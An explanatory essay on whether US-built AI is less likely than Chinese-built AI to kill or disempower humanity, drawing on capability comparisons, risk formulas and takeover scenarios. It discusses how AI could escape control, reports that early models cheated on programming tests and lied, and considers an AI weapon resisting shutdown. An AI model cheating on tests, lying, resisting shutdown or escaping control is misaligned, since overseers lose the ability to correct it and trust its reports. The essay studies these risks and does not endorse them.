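# Is AI built in the United States more likely to leave humanity alive than AI built elsewhere?

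## The question, the developers and the main positions

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think a sufficiently capable system could kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. Whether that danger depends on where a system is built is disputed in AI policy, though much policy already assumes one answer.

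The answer matters to developers deciding how fast to proceed. A developer that fears its own next model can test it for longer, hold it back or stop training. The usual argument against doing so is that a rival would carry on and that its AI would be more dangerous. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. It calls for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and faster adoption of AI in democracies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues along similar lines in a joint congressional report on Chinese models, published in November. It compares the models to the Huawei telecoms equipment that American carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012, and it recommends building an American alternative.

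Rushing AI development at home adds risk, though some of that risk might be worth accepting if the rival's AI would be more dangerous. If it would not be, one of the main reasons for accepting the risk disappears.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI in existence. Several say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

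Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what its designers intend. It is a matter of degree because developers train a modern model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it performs well in training, and then test the result. A well-aligned system does what its designers intend, whether or not their intentions are good.

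Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling another company's models causes conflict. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

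A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example.

### Who builds frontier AI, and where

| Country | Developer | Head office | Best-known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | San Francisco | Claude |
| United States | OpenAI | San Francisco | GPT |
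| United States (owner) | Google DeepMind | London | Gemini |
| United States | Meta | Menlo Park, California | Llama |
| United States | xAI | Palo Alto, California | Grok |
| China | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | DeepSeek V and R series |
| China | Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen |
| China | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Beijing | GLM |
| China | Moonshot AI | Beijing | Kimi |
| France | Mistral | Paris | Mistral |

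The phrase "American AI" can be imprecise. Google DeepMind, for example, began as a British company and still has its head office in London, but Google's parent, Alphabet, owns it, and the data sets that compare countries generally count its Gemini models as American.

The Chinese companies also vary. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Alibaba is an internet conglomerate. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. Its 2025 revenue was tiny compared with that of the leading American companies, at $105 million according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

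Much of the outside evidence on these developers comes from three bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models for the US government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and grades companies on their safety practices.

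### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The range reflects both real differences between models and differences in how they were measured.

The longest estimate of the gap is from the spring, when *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

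CAISI combined each model's test scores into a single level of ability using a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is from one table of results. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty.

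CAISI estimated capability scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with each field weighted equally. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

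DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro 90%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. The private result probably deserves more weight, because developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes unintentionally when the questions leak into the training data.

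CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, though it committed to its list of tests in advance. In their technical paper, DeepSeek's engineers also conceded a gap, which they estimated at three to six months. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes that estimate in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

Later models have done somewhat better. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months.

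Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same July, and the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together, on hacking only. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate the gap in months, but it shows K3 clearly behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never turned one into full control over what the target program runs, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

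Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed some of that distance when it came out in October 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that it roughly equalled Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The institute tracks open-weight models as a group and had estimated in July that they trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the newer gap has broadly held. The frontier has moved in the meantime. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break the institute's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had, as Martin (2026) noted in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

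Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

All such figures depend on how the analyst converts scores into time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes three methods. The analyst can match the Chinese model to the American model just above it in ability, which gives a shorter lag, or to the one just below, which gives a longer lag. The analyst can also fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, but this hides sudden jumps.

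In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier on the same index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month and 8-point figures can both be right, because a sudden jump at the frontier opens a wide gap in points before much time has passed.

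The gap looks even smaller when measured in percent. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report from earlier in 2026 that put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3%. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, because when two models both score above 90% on a test, a few points between them may represent a good deal of development time.

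CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with the frontier covers only publicly available models, and companies sometimes hold back their strongest ones. Anthropic, for instance, gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026.

The gap also depends on what Americans do. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other channels. The second part may be shrinking. Z.ai has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between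 its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November.

### Three positions

The American-advantage claim is that developers in the United States are more likely than others to produce a system that humanity survives. Anthropic comes close to making this claim. In its paper, it argues mainly from what an authoritarian state could do with powerful AI, such as automated repression and military coercion, but it adds that safety practice in Chinese companies lags behind American practice and that a close race would push both sides to cut corners. It wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Several participants in a 2025 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, put more weight on the developers' surroundings, pointing to America's freer press, its checks on government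 and its much larger community of safety researchers.

The no-difference claim is that no country's developers are more likely than another's to build AI that leaves humanity alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, defend a strong version of it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it, because nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers want. One participant in the LessWrong thread who favours the United States granted, after a long defence of American ideals, that the builder's country does not matter if alignment turns out to be impossible.

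A third group suspects that China may be better placed to stop a dangerous AI system before it escapes control. The argument draws on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies China's ruling elite. On this view, the Chinese Communist Party is so intent on keeping power that it would treat an AI it could not control as a threat to its rule, and it has the means to halt a company's work. The argument is about the government's readiness to step in, so a person can accept it and still think that Chinese companies do less about safety than American ones.

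## Human survival, human control and whose values prevail

People who argue about whether American AI would be safer often mean different things by "safer". Some mean that the AI itself is less likely to destroy or overpower humanity. Others mean that people are less likely to use it to commit mass murder, or that the resulting world will be freer and better governed. A country could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

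### Three meanings of "safer"

The narrowest standard is survival, which an AI system meets if it neither kills humanity nor permanently takes away people's ability to run their own affairs. The usual fear is a misaligned takeover, in which a system seizes control against everyone's wishes, including its makers'. The makers' politics would then hardly matter, because they would no longer control the system.

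In mass-casualty misuse, by contrast, the AI obeys a user who wants to kill. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries, for example, that a model could guide a person of average ability through a biological attack over weeks or months, helping to fix each mistake. Such an attack might kill millions without causing human extinction. Amodei discusses one possible exception, "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to break down mirror organisms, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life.

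Misuse and takeover call for different precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. A company can be good at preventing misuse but poor at keeping control of its models. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons, at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The filter would do little to restrain a model with dangerous goals of its own.

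The quality of the surviving world is the broadest standard. It covers most of what people argue about in politics, such as who rules, whether citizens can speak freely and remove their leaders, and who gets the wealth that AI creates. People disagree about these things but mostly agree that humanity should survive. For example, a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) official and an American senator may want very different futures, but neither wants to be killed by an AI.

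### Three hard cases

If a dictator owned a superintelligence that obeyed every order, humanity would survive provided the dictator wanted other people alive. But the system would also carry out a massacre if ordered to, and life under it might be dreadful. The research group Forethought suggests in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a person who seized the world with AI might plausibly do more harm than an AI that seized it alone, because future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Forethought calls this a rough note and has limited confidence in it. The note also compares how good the future would be overall, so someone who cared only about keeping people alive could reach the opposite answer.

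If the dictator's rule can never end, nearly everyone has permanently lost power, though to a human rather than an AI. Calling this a terrible future is clearer than calling it a misaligned takeover, because the two problems have different remedies. Better alignment research makes an AI takeover less likely, but it could also make the dictator's AI more obedient.

A laboratory whose staff sincerely want AI to benefit everyone could still rush, skip some tests, and train a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. A free society can pass its values on to a superintelligence only if its engineers know how and take the time. Even without an AI takeover, the same carelessness could let a terrorist misuse a model that obeyed its users perfectly.

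A system that refuses its own government's order is harder to classify. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that an automated drone army might carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers would refuse. He proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This could involve giving a legal panel or the courts an off switch, training the weapons to seek out legitimate authority, or both.

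Such a refusal might prevent a coup. But a machine that decides which orders are legitimate can decide wrongly, and its operators may struggle to tell a principled refusal from a malfunction. People are still in charge of a machine that declines to fire if it lets them switch it off and retrain it, but not if it resists the shutdown, however good its reasons for disobeying.

A refusal also does not always mean that alignment has failed. A weapon trained to reject unlawful orders is working as its designers intended when it rejects one, though a regime that wanted unconditional obedience would consider the same behaviour a defect.

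### How arguments slide between the meanings

Many well-known calls for America to win the AI race are about values. The post *China Derangement Syndrome* collects several of them. Alec Stapp, who co-founded a Washington think tank, wants free and open societies to be able to defend themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen fears that a darker Chinese vision will displace the American way of life, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of authoritarian movements that would use AI to cement their power. These statements are about what people would do with powerful AI, and none gives a reason to think a Chinese system would be more likely to escape its makers' control.

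In private, the two concerns can be hard to separate. In a 2026 online discussion of why a Chinese win would be worse, one participant attributed about two fifths of the harm to a greater risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happened. The participant added that China is most likely to win if the race is close, and that a close race probably leads everyone to cut more corners. Some of the added takeover risk may therefore come from the closeness of the race and not from anything Chinese developers do differently.

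Another participant had noticed the same people naming takeover as their central worry on one occasion and Chinese values on another, apparently depending on what would persuade the listener. These are the impressions of a few people, and at least one other person in the discussion had a different experience. Still, it would be useful to ask anyone who makes the argument whether they would hold the same view if they knew that both countries' systems were equally likely to stay under control.

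In its paper on competition with China, Anthropic moves between whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves. It writes that the political systems where advanced AI originates will help determine both, as well as whose security the technology protects. A government's character is good evidence about whose interests an obedient AI would serve, but much weaker evidence about whether engineers can make AI obedient. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies use AI to watch an ethnic minority, which shows how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI that works as intended.

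Some of Anthropic's evidence on safety practice also concerns misuse, such as how readily Chinese models comply with malicious requests. A model that helps a criminal is still doing what its user wants, so this is a different problem from an AI takeover that nobody wants. Weak safeguards may be a sign that a developer is careless in general, but that inference needs its own support.

In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, minerals and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. The case for American leadership rests on an assumption about alignment that its supporters often leave unstated, although Bauschard's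 question does not show that control will fail.

### The case against authoritarian AI

If we grant that assumption, we have strong reasons to worry about an AI that serves an authoritarian government. A ruler who wants to crush dissent has always needed police, soldiers and informers, and some of them refuse to do the worst things. Anthropic and Amodei think AI could remove this limit.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how a government might combine several uses of AI to stay in power. An AI able to break into most computer systems could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so. Swarms of armed drones could follow these people. AI companions could gradually change the opinions of people who had talked to them for years, while another system advised the ruler on strategy. Citizens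 without comparable AI would have little chance of overthrowing such a government.

According to Anthropic, Chinese state security agencies in Xinjiang have already combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications into a system of repression too large for humans to run alone. China has also exported surveillance technology to other autocracies. Better AI models would make this surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

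The argument extends to military power. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also expects that a government could deploy some new abilities within weeks. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also worries that a lead could keep growing, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

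Bauschard doubts that a better model would lead to military domination, since an army also needs factories, energy and logistics. China is strong in many of these. But Amodei's argument does not depend entirely on conquest, because even if the great powers were evenly matched, each autocracy could still use its AI to repress its own population permanently.

Democracies have defences against a leader who wants to turn AI on the public, and China mostly lacks them. An American president who tried would have to contend with courts, Congress, elections and a free press. These checks are probably the best reason to prefer that the United States control an obedient superintelligence.

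Democratic safeguards are also less secure than they look. Amodei worries most about the CCP using AI to seize power, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He reasons that AI tools need very few people to operate them, so officials could bypass safeguards that depend on many people's cooperation.

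Amodei says, for example, that the US Constitution would probably not stop the government from recording conversations in public places on a huge scale. Until recently nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Agencies can also buy personal data from private brokers and analyse it in bulk, and Amodei wants Congress to close that loophole. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

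### McCluskey's scenarios

In *Beating China to ASI* (2025), the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey addresses the argument about values by asking how much it would matter which country reached artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. He sets extinction aside and assumes that AIs will be fully aligned with at least one human, and that their effects will be about as large as those of the industrial revolution, or somewhat larger.

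He starts from the premise that people before the industrial revolution would have been surprised by its political results, including mass democracy and the welfare state. Today's governments may be an equally poor guide to what comes after superintelligence. He therefore considers possible outcomes ranging from highly concentrated power to something close to the present.

| What happens to power | Whom McCluskey would rather see first |
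|---|---|
| One person commands an AI able to conquer the world | Depends on the leader's character far more than the country |
| One AI rules for the benefit of a broad group | No clear preference |
| Several projects reach the same level | Being first brings no lasting advantage |
| An AI company becomes a kind of world government run by its shareholders | The United States, but not strongly |
| Attack adverts and manipulation ruin democratic elections | China, weakly |
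| Elites no longer need the public's cooperation and abandon democracy | Little difference, with a slightly better culture in the United States |
| AI gives voters, or party members in China, far better advice | Probably little difference |
| Governments carry on much as before | The United States, clearly |

McCluskey thinks the last of these is the least likely. He argues that a single ruler who was secure in power would gain little from hurting people, so even a little altruism might produce a good result. The main danger would be a psychopathic ruler. He considers Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan fairly free of psychopathy but has little confidence in the current leaders of either China or the United States. He concludes that leaders vary much more within each country than between the two.

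This is a judgement about a few individuals, and Deng is an awkward example because he approved the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, the sort of conduct that people who fear authoritarian AI have in mind. It is also far from certain that a secure ruler would become less repressive, since some rulers repress people out of conviction as well as fear.

Even if leaders vary a great deal within both countries, one country may still produce dangerous leaders more often. Courts and elections are supposed to make it less likely that such a person gains absolute power, and the quality of today's politicians is not enough to show whether they do. McCluskey's scenarios do weaken the assumption that an American victory would preserve American democracy. He still slightly prefers the United States, but thinks it matters much more which scenario comes about.

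### American uses of AI and the view from elsewhere

Another reply is that the United States already uses AI in ways Americans would condemn in China. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay published on LessWrong in 2026, applies Anthropic's charges against China to the United States. Its author accuses the White House of using AI to help breach international law, assist in illegal wars and hack governments and companies abroad. The author also says the administration tried to harm an American company that had raised safety concerns, and has shown itself open to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In a later comment, the author imagines Washington automating its sanctions so that foreigners could no longer afford to hold positions it disliked.

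The list is one writer's summary, and some of it depends on contested judgements about the law. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who treats military use as a sign of authoritarian intent, because both governments want AI for war and espionage. Amodei defends supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, arguing that democracies must be able to resist autocracies.

The list does not include a domestic system comparable to the one in Xinjiang. That difference matters a lot to Americans, but it may matter less to people in third countries, who have more reason to fear a foreign government's armed forces than its treatment of its own citizens. *China won't win the AI race* was written by someone who lives in a country allied with the United States and would still probably be happier with an American win on these grounds, but it cites a Gallup poll in which both powers have negative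 net approval around the world.

Some Chinese researchers worry about American companies controlling advanced AI, much as Americans worry about Chinese control. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap. Liu says he keeps working partly because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, which is also the standard reason American developers give.

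### When repression and conquest threaten survival

A bad government and a rogue AI are separate dangers, but one can lead to the other, most directly through war. Amodei suspects that very capable AI might locate and attack nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might strike while it still could, and the resulting nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity even if every AI followed orders.

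Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead in AI to deter aggression, while Bauschard asks how China would respond to the United States gaining one. If Chinese leaders believed the lead would soon leave them defenceless, war could become more likely, whatever Washington intended and even if neither side were authoritarian.

Repression can also destroy a society's ability to correct its mistakes. McCluskey recalls that the CCP's worst disaster happened when officials who wanted to please Mao convinced him that China had achieved agricultural miracles. The resulting famine killed tens of millions of people. Frightened subordinates might likewise tell a leader that a dangerous AI was under control, and nobody could overrule the leader's decision to use it.

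McCluskey expects superintelligence to cure many such delusions. That would help only once the system was trustworthy, and the most dangerous decisions may come earlier, while people are still trying to find out whether it is. A permanent regime would also keep building new systems and risk a fatal error with each one. The same could happen in the United States if a small group with an automated army no longer needed to listen to voters, judges or its own engineers.

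Much repression has no such connection with survival. Censoring a chatbot's answers about Tiananmen or tracking Uyghurs through a city does not in itself make a superintelligence more likely to turn on its makers. These practices are reasons to oppose the governments that use them, whether or not AI ever endangers humanity. They can also be reasons to want an American lead. But if getting that lead means building superintelligence faster and with less testing, its supporters are accepting a higher chance of human extinction in exchange for a freer world if humanity survives. How much extra risk that is worth depends on how likely each country's AI is to escape control, which can't be estimated from a government's record of repression.

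## How a comparison between countries should be made

Companies build AI, so the chance that a country's AI escapes control depends on which of its companies first builds AI powerful enough to do so, and on how careful that company is. It also depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

### Adding up a country's developers

Suppose the first superintelligence settles humanity's fate, and a developer in country c builds it. The risk of catastrophe, meaning here that the AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it, is then a weighted sum:

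P(catastrophe | c first) = Σᵢ P(i first | c first) × P(catastrophe | i first)

The vertical bar means "given that", and Σᵢ means the sum over every developer i in the country. Each developer's risk counts in proportion to its chance of winning.

The table below applies the formula to an invented Country A, which has three developers.

| Developer | Risk of catastrophe if it is first | Chance of being first, if the careful developer leads | Chance of being first, if the careless developer leads |
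|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Careless | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| **Country A's risk** | | **18%** | **43%** |

The plain average of the risks from Country A's three developers is 30%, which is too high if the careful developer leads and much too low if the careless one does. If every developer in Country B carries a risk of 35%, Country A has the lower average and the most careful developer. Superintelligence would still be more dangerous coming from Country A if its careless developer were ahead.

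A careless developer may well have the strongest models, since skipping tests saves time. That has not obviously happened so far. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its best grade to Anthropic, which also makes some of the strongest models, and a failing grade to xAI, another American company. But a less careful company could still take the lead, and a description of "American practice" based on Anthropic alone would leave out the companies most likely to cause trouble.

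The formula also shows where improvement would help most. If the careless developer leads, halving its risk cuts Country A's total from 43% to 25%, while halving the careful developer's risk lowers the total by only half a percentage point. If the government took over AI development near the end, its project would need its own row, because the officials in charge might be more or less careful than the companies they replaced.

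### When care makes a difference

The risk from a developer's AI depends on how hard alignment is as well as on the developer's conduct. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

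Call these cases easy, middling and hopeless. In the simplest model, every builder succeeds in the easy cases and every builder fails in the hopeless ones, so care matters only in the middling cases:

P(survival) = P(easy) + P(middling) × s

Here s is the builder's chance of success in a middling case. The next table uses invented numbers, with s at 60% for a careful builder and 30% for a careless one.

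| Outlook | Easy | Middling | Hopeless | Survival, careful builder | Survival, careless builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 30% | 40% | 30% | 54% | 42% |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 15% | 80% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Optimistic | 80% | 15% | 5% | 89% | 84.5% |

In the mixed outlook, for example, the careful builder's figure is 30% plus 60% of 40%, or 54%. The gap between the builders is 30% of the middling share, or 12 percentage points in the mixed outlook and 4.5 in the other two. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree, for opposite reasons, that who builds superintelligence matters fairly little.

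People who disagree about the overall danger can still agree on how much a builder's care improves the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. In every row, the careful builder's odds are roughly one and a half times the careless builder's. But anyone deciding how much to sacrifice for a careful builder needs the difference in percentage points, which depends on the overall danger.

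Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is almost certainly hopeless, at least for AI built with present methods, but others are less sure. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* discusses a finer scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and a famously hard problem in theoretical computer science, to impossible. A problem the size of Apollo, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, would be expensive but affordable.

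Even researchers at Anthropic place the problem at different points on this scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but sees little evidence yet to rule out an Apollo-sized problem. His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He recalls that some early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests or lied often, but he thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

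These views leave much room for intermediate cases, where the claim of an American advantage is strongest. But they come mainly from experience with models that people can still supervise, and superintelligence may be different.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues, in reply to Hubinger, that careless builders might fail even when alignment is easy. The simple model also leaves out this possibility. If the careless builder survived only 80% of the easy cases, its overall chance of survival in the mixed outlook would drop from 42% to 36%, and the careful builder's advantage would grow from 12 percentage points to 18.

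In hopeless cases, humanity survives only if nobody builds the system. Anthropic writes that its role would then be to gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and to sound the alarm. Survival would then depend on whether companies would stop or their governments would make them stop. Suppose hopeless cases make up 80% of the total and one country is 10 percentage points more likely than another to stop in time. If nobody else went ahead, that would add 8 points to the chance of survival, nearly twice what careful engineering adds in the pessimistic outlook. The country with the more careful engineers may not be the one more likely to stop. A participant in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* expects governments will at some point have to shut down or take over popular and profitable AI projects, and would not bet on the United States to do it.

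### How much care might cost

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks a developer has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it is willing to spend about 5% more on precautions than short-sighted commercial interest would justify. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, he explains that "reasonable" might mean only even odds. He was replying to another participant, who had written that 5% "would be enough", and wanted to make clear that a large risk would remain.

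If he is right, developers in either country could take this much care. If the whole 5% were extra time, a year-long project would finish less than three weeks late, which is short compared with the American lead of four to eight months. The difference between countries would then depend on whether their developers were willing to take that care.

To judge from Greenblatt's figure how much that willingness is worth, we also need to know the chance of survival without the extra spending. The spending would hardly matter if a developer had a 45% chance without it, but the same 5% would be very well spent if the chance were only 10%. Another participant asked Greenblatt what it would cost to reduce the risk to 25%, 10% or 1%. From those numbers we could tell whether a richer or more patient country could buy much more safety than a poorer one. His 5% is also one researcher's judgement about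 systems that do not yet exist.

### What would happen otherwise

Few real decisions offer a choice between a world with American superintelligence and a world with Chinese superintelligence, though people often compare the two. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests that the usual choice is whether a Chinese system follows an American one after three to six months or after six to 12 months.

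If both countries build superintelligence, humanity may have to survive both systems. This example uses the mixed outlook and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the American builder is the careful one. If the first system can prevent any later one from doing harm, only the first matters, and the chance of survival is 54% if the United States builds it and 42% if China does. If the first system can't do this, both builders have to succeed, and the chance is 30% + 40% × 60% × 30%, or about 37%, whichever country goes first.

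Going first therefore makes humanity safer only to the extent that the winner can stop a later system from causing a catastrophe. The winner might strengthen everyone's defences or share a working alignment method. It might also try to disable the rival's project, which could start a war.

The 37% figure assumes that the two builders succeed or fail independently in the middling cases. But developers in both countries use similar methods, and some Chinese companies reportedly distill American models, so the two builders would probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the careful builder succeeded whenever the careless one did, the figure would rise to 42%, which is still no better than having the careless builder alone.

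Delaying the Chinese system by a few months could still help if American developers used the time for safety work, but whether they would depends on how companies behave in a race.

For a single company, the realistic alternative may be another company in the same country. Several American companies are at or near the frontier, so if one of them stopped, another would probably take its place. If the careful developer in Country A leads and then withdraws, and its two rivals keep the same chances relative to each other, the ordinary developer has a 75% chance of being first and the careless one 25%. The country's risk then rises from 18% to 30%. The careful developer would have been right to fear that a worse developer would take over, but that developer would be a domestic competitor.

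It is also possible that nobody will build superintelligence for some time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this as the least bad plan it knows of, but does not predict that it will happen.

Suppose that ten more years of research moved 20 percentage points from the hopeless column to the middling column in the mixed outlook. Humanity's chance of survival with a careful builder would rise from 54% to 66%. That 12-point gain equals the gain from replacing a careless builder with a careful one. Delay might help careless builders too, if the best methods became standard practice in the meantime.

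No company can arrange such a delay alone. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. But all three set the condition that well-funded rivals, including those in the other country, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. An official deciding whether to seek a treaty should compare racing with a delay, allowing for the chance that talks fail, while an engineer deciding whether to start a training run next week has less reason to count on a delay.

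### Which evidence deserves the most weight

All the evidence about developers comes from systems weaker than the ones that might kill everyone. Some of it is still more useful than the rest, especially evidence of what a developer did when caution meant giving up something it wanted.

The comparison should probably give the most weight to what companies actually do, such as which tests they run and how they act on the results. A company that holds back a profitable model shows that it will give up revenue for caution at least once, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. But Anthropic was worried about misuse by hackers, so its decision is weaker evidence of how it would treat a model that seemed to have dangerous goals of its own. Caution will also become more expensive, and a company that gives up a few months of sales might not give up a superintelligence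 worth trillions of dollars.

Past conduct is the next best guide because it includes behaviour in real emergencies, but the cases are few, and many are old or involve other technologies. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant cites China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a reason to expect secrecy about AI, but concedes that the United States kept the Manhattan Project secret too. The people now running governments and AI companies may also behave differently from their predecessors.

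Laws apply to careless companies as well as careful ones. In Country A, a law that brought the careless developer up to the ordinary standard could do more good than any improvement at the best company. But regulators have to enforce the law, and a government that wants to win a race may grant exemptions just when the law matters most. A law written for today's models may also require tests that would miss the dangers of later models.

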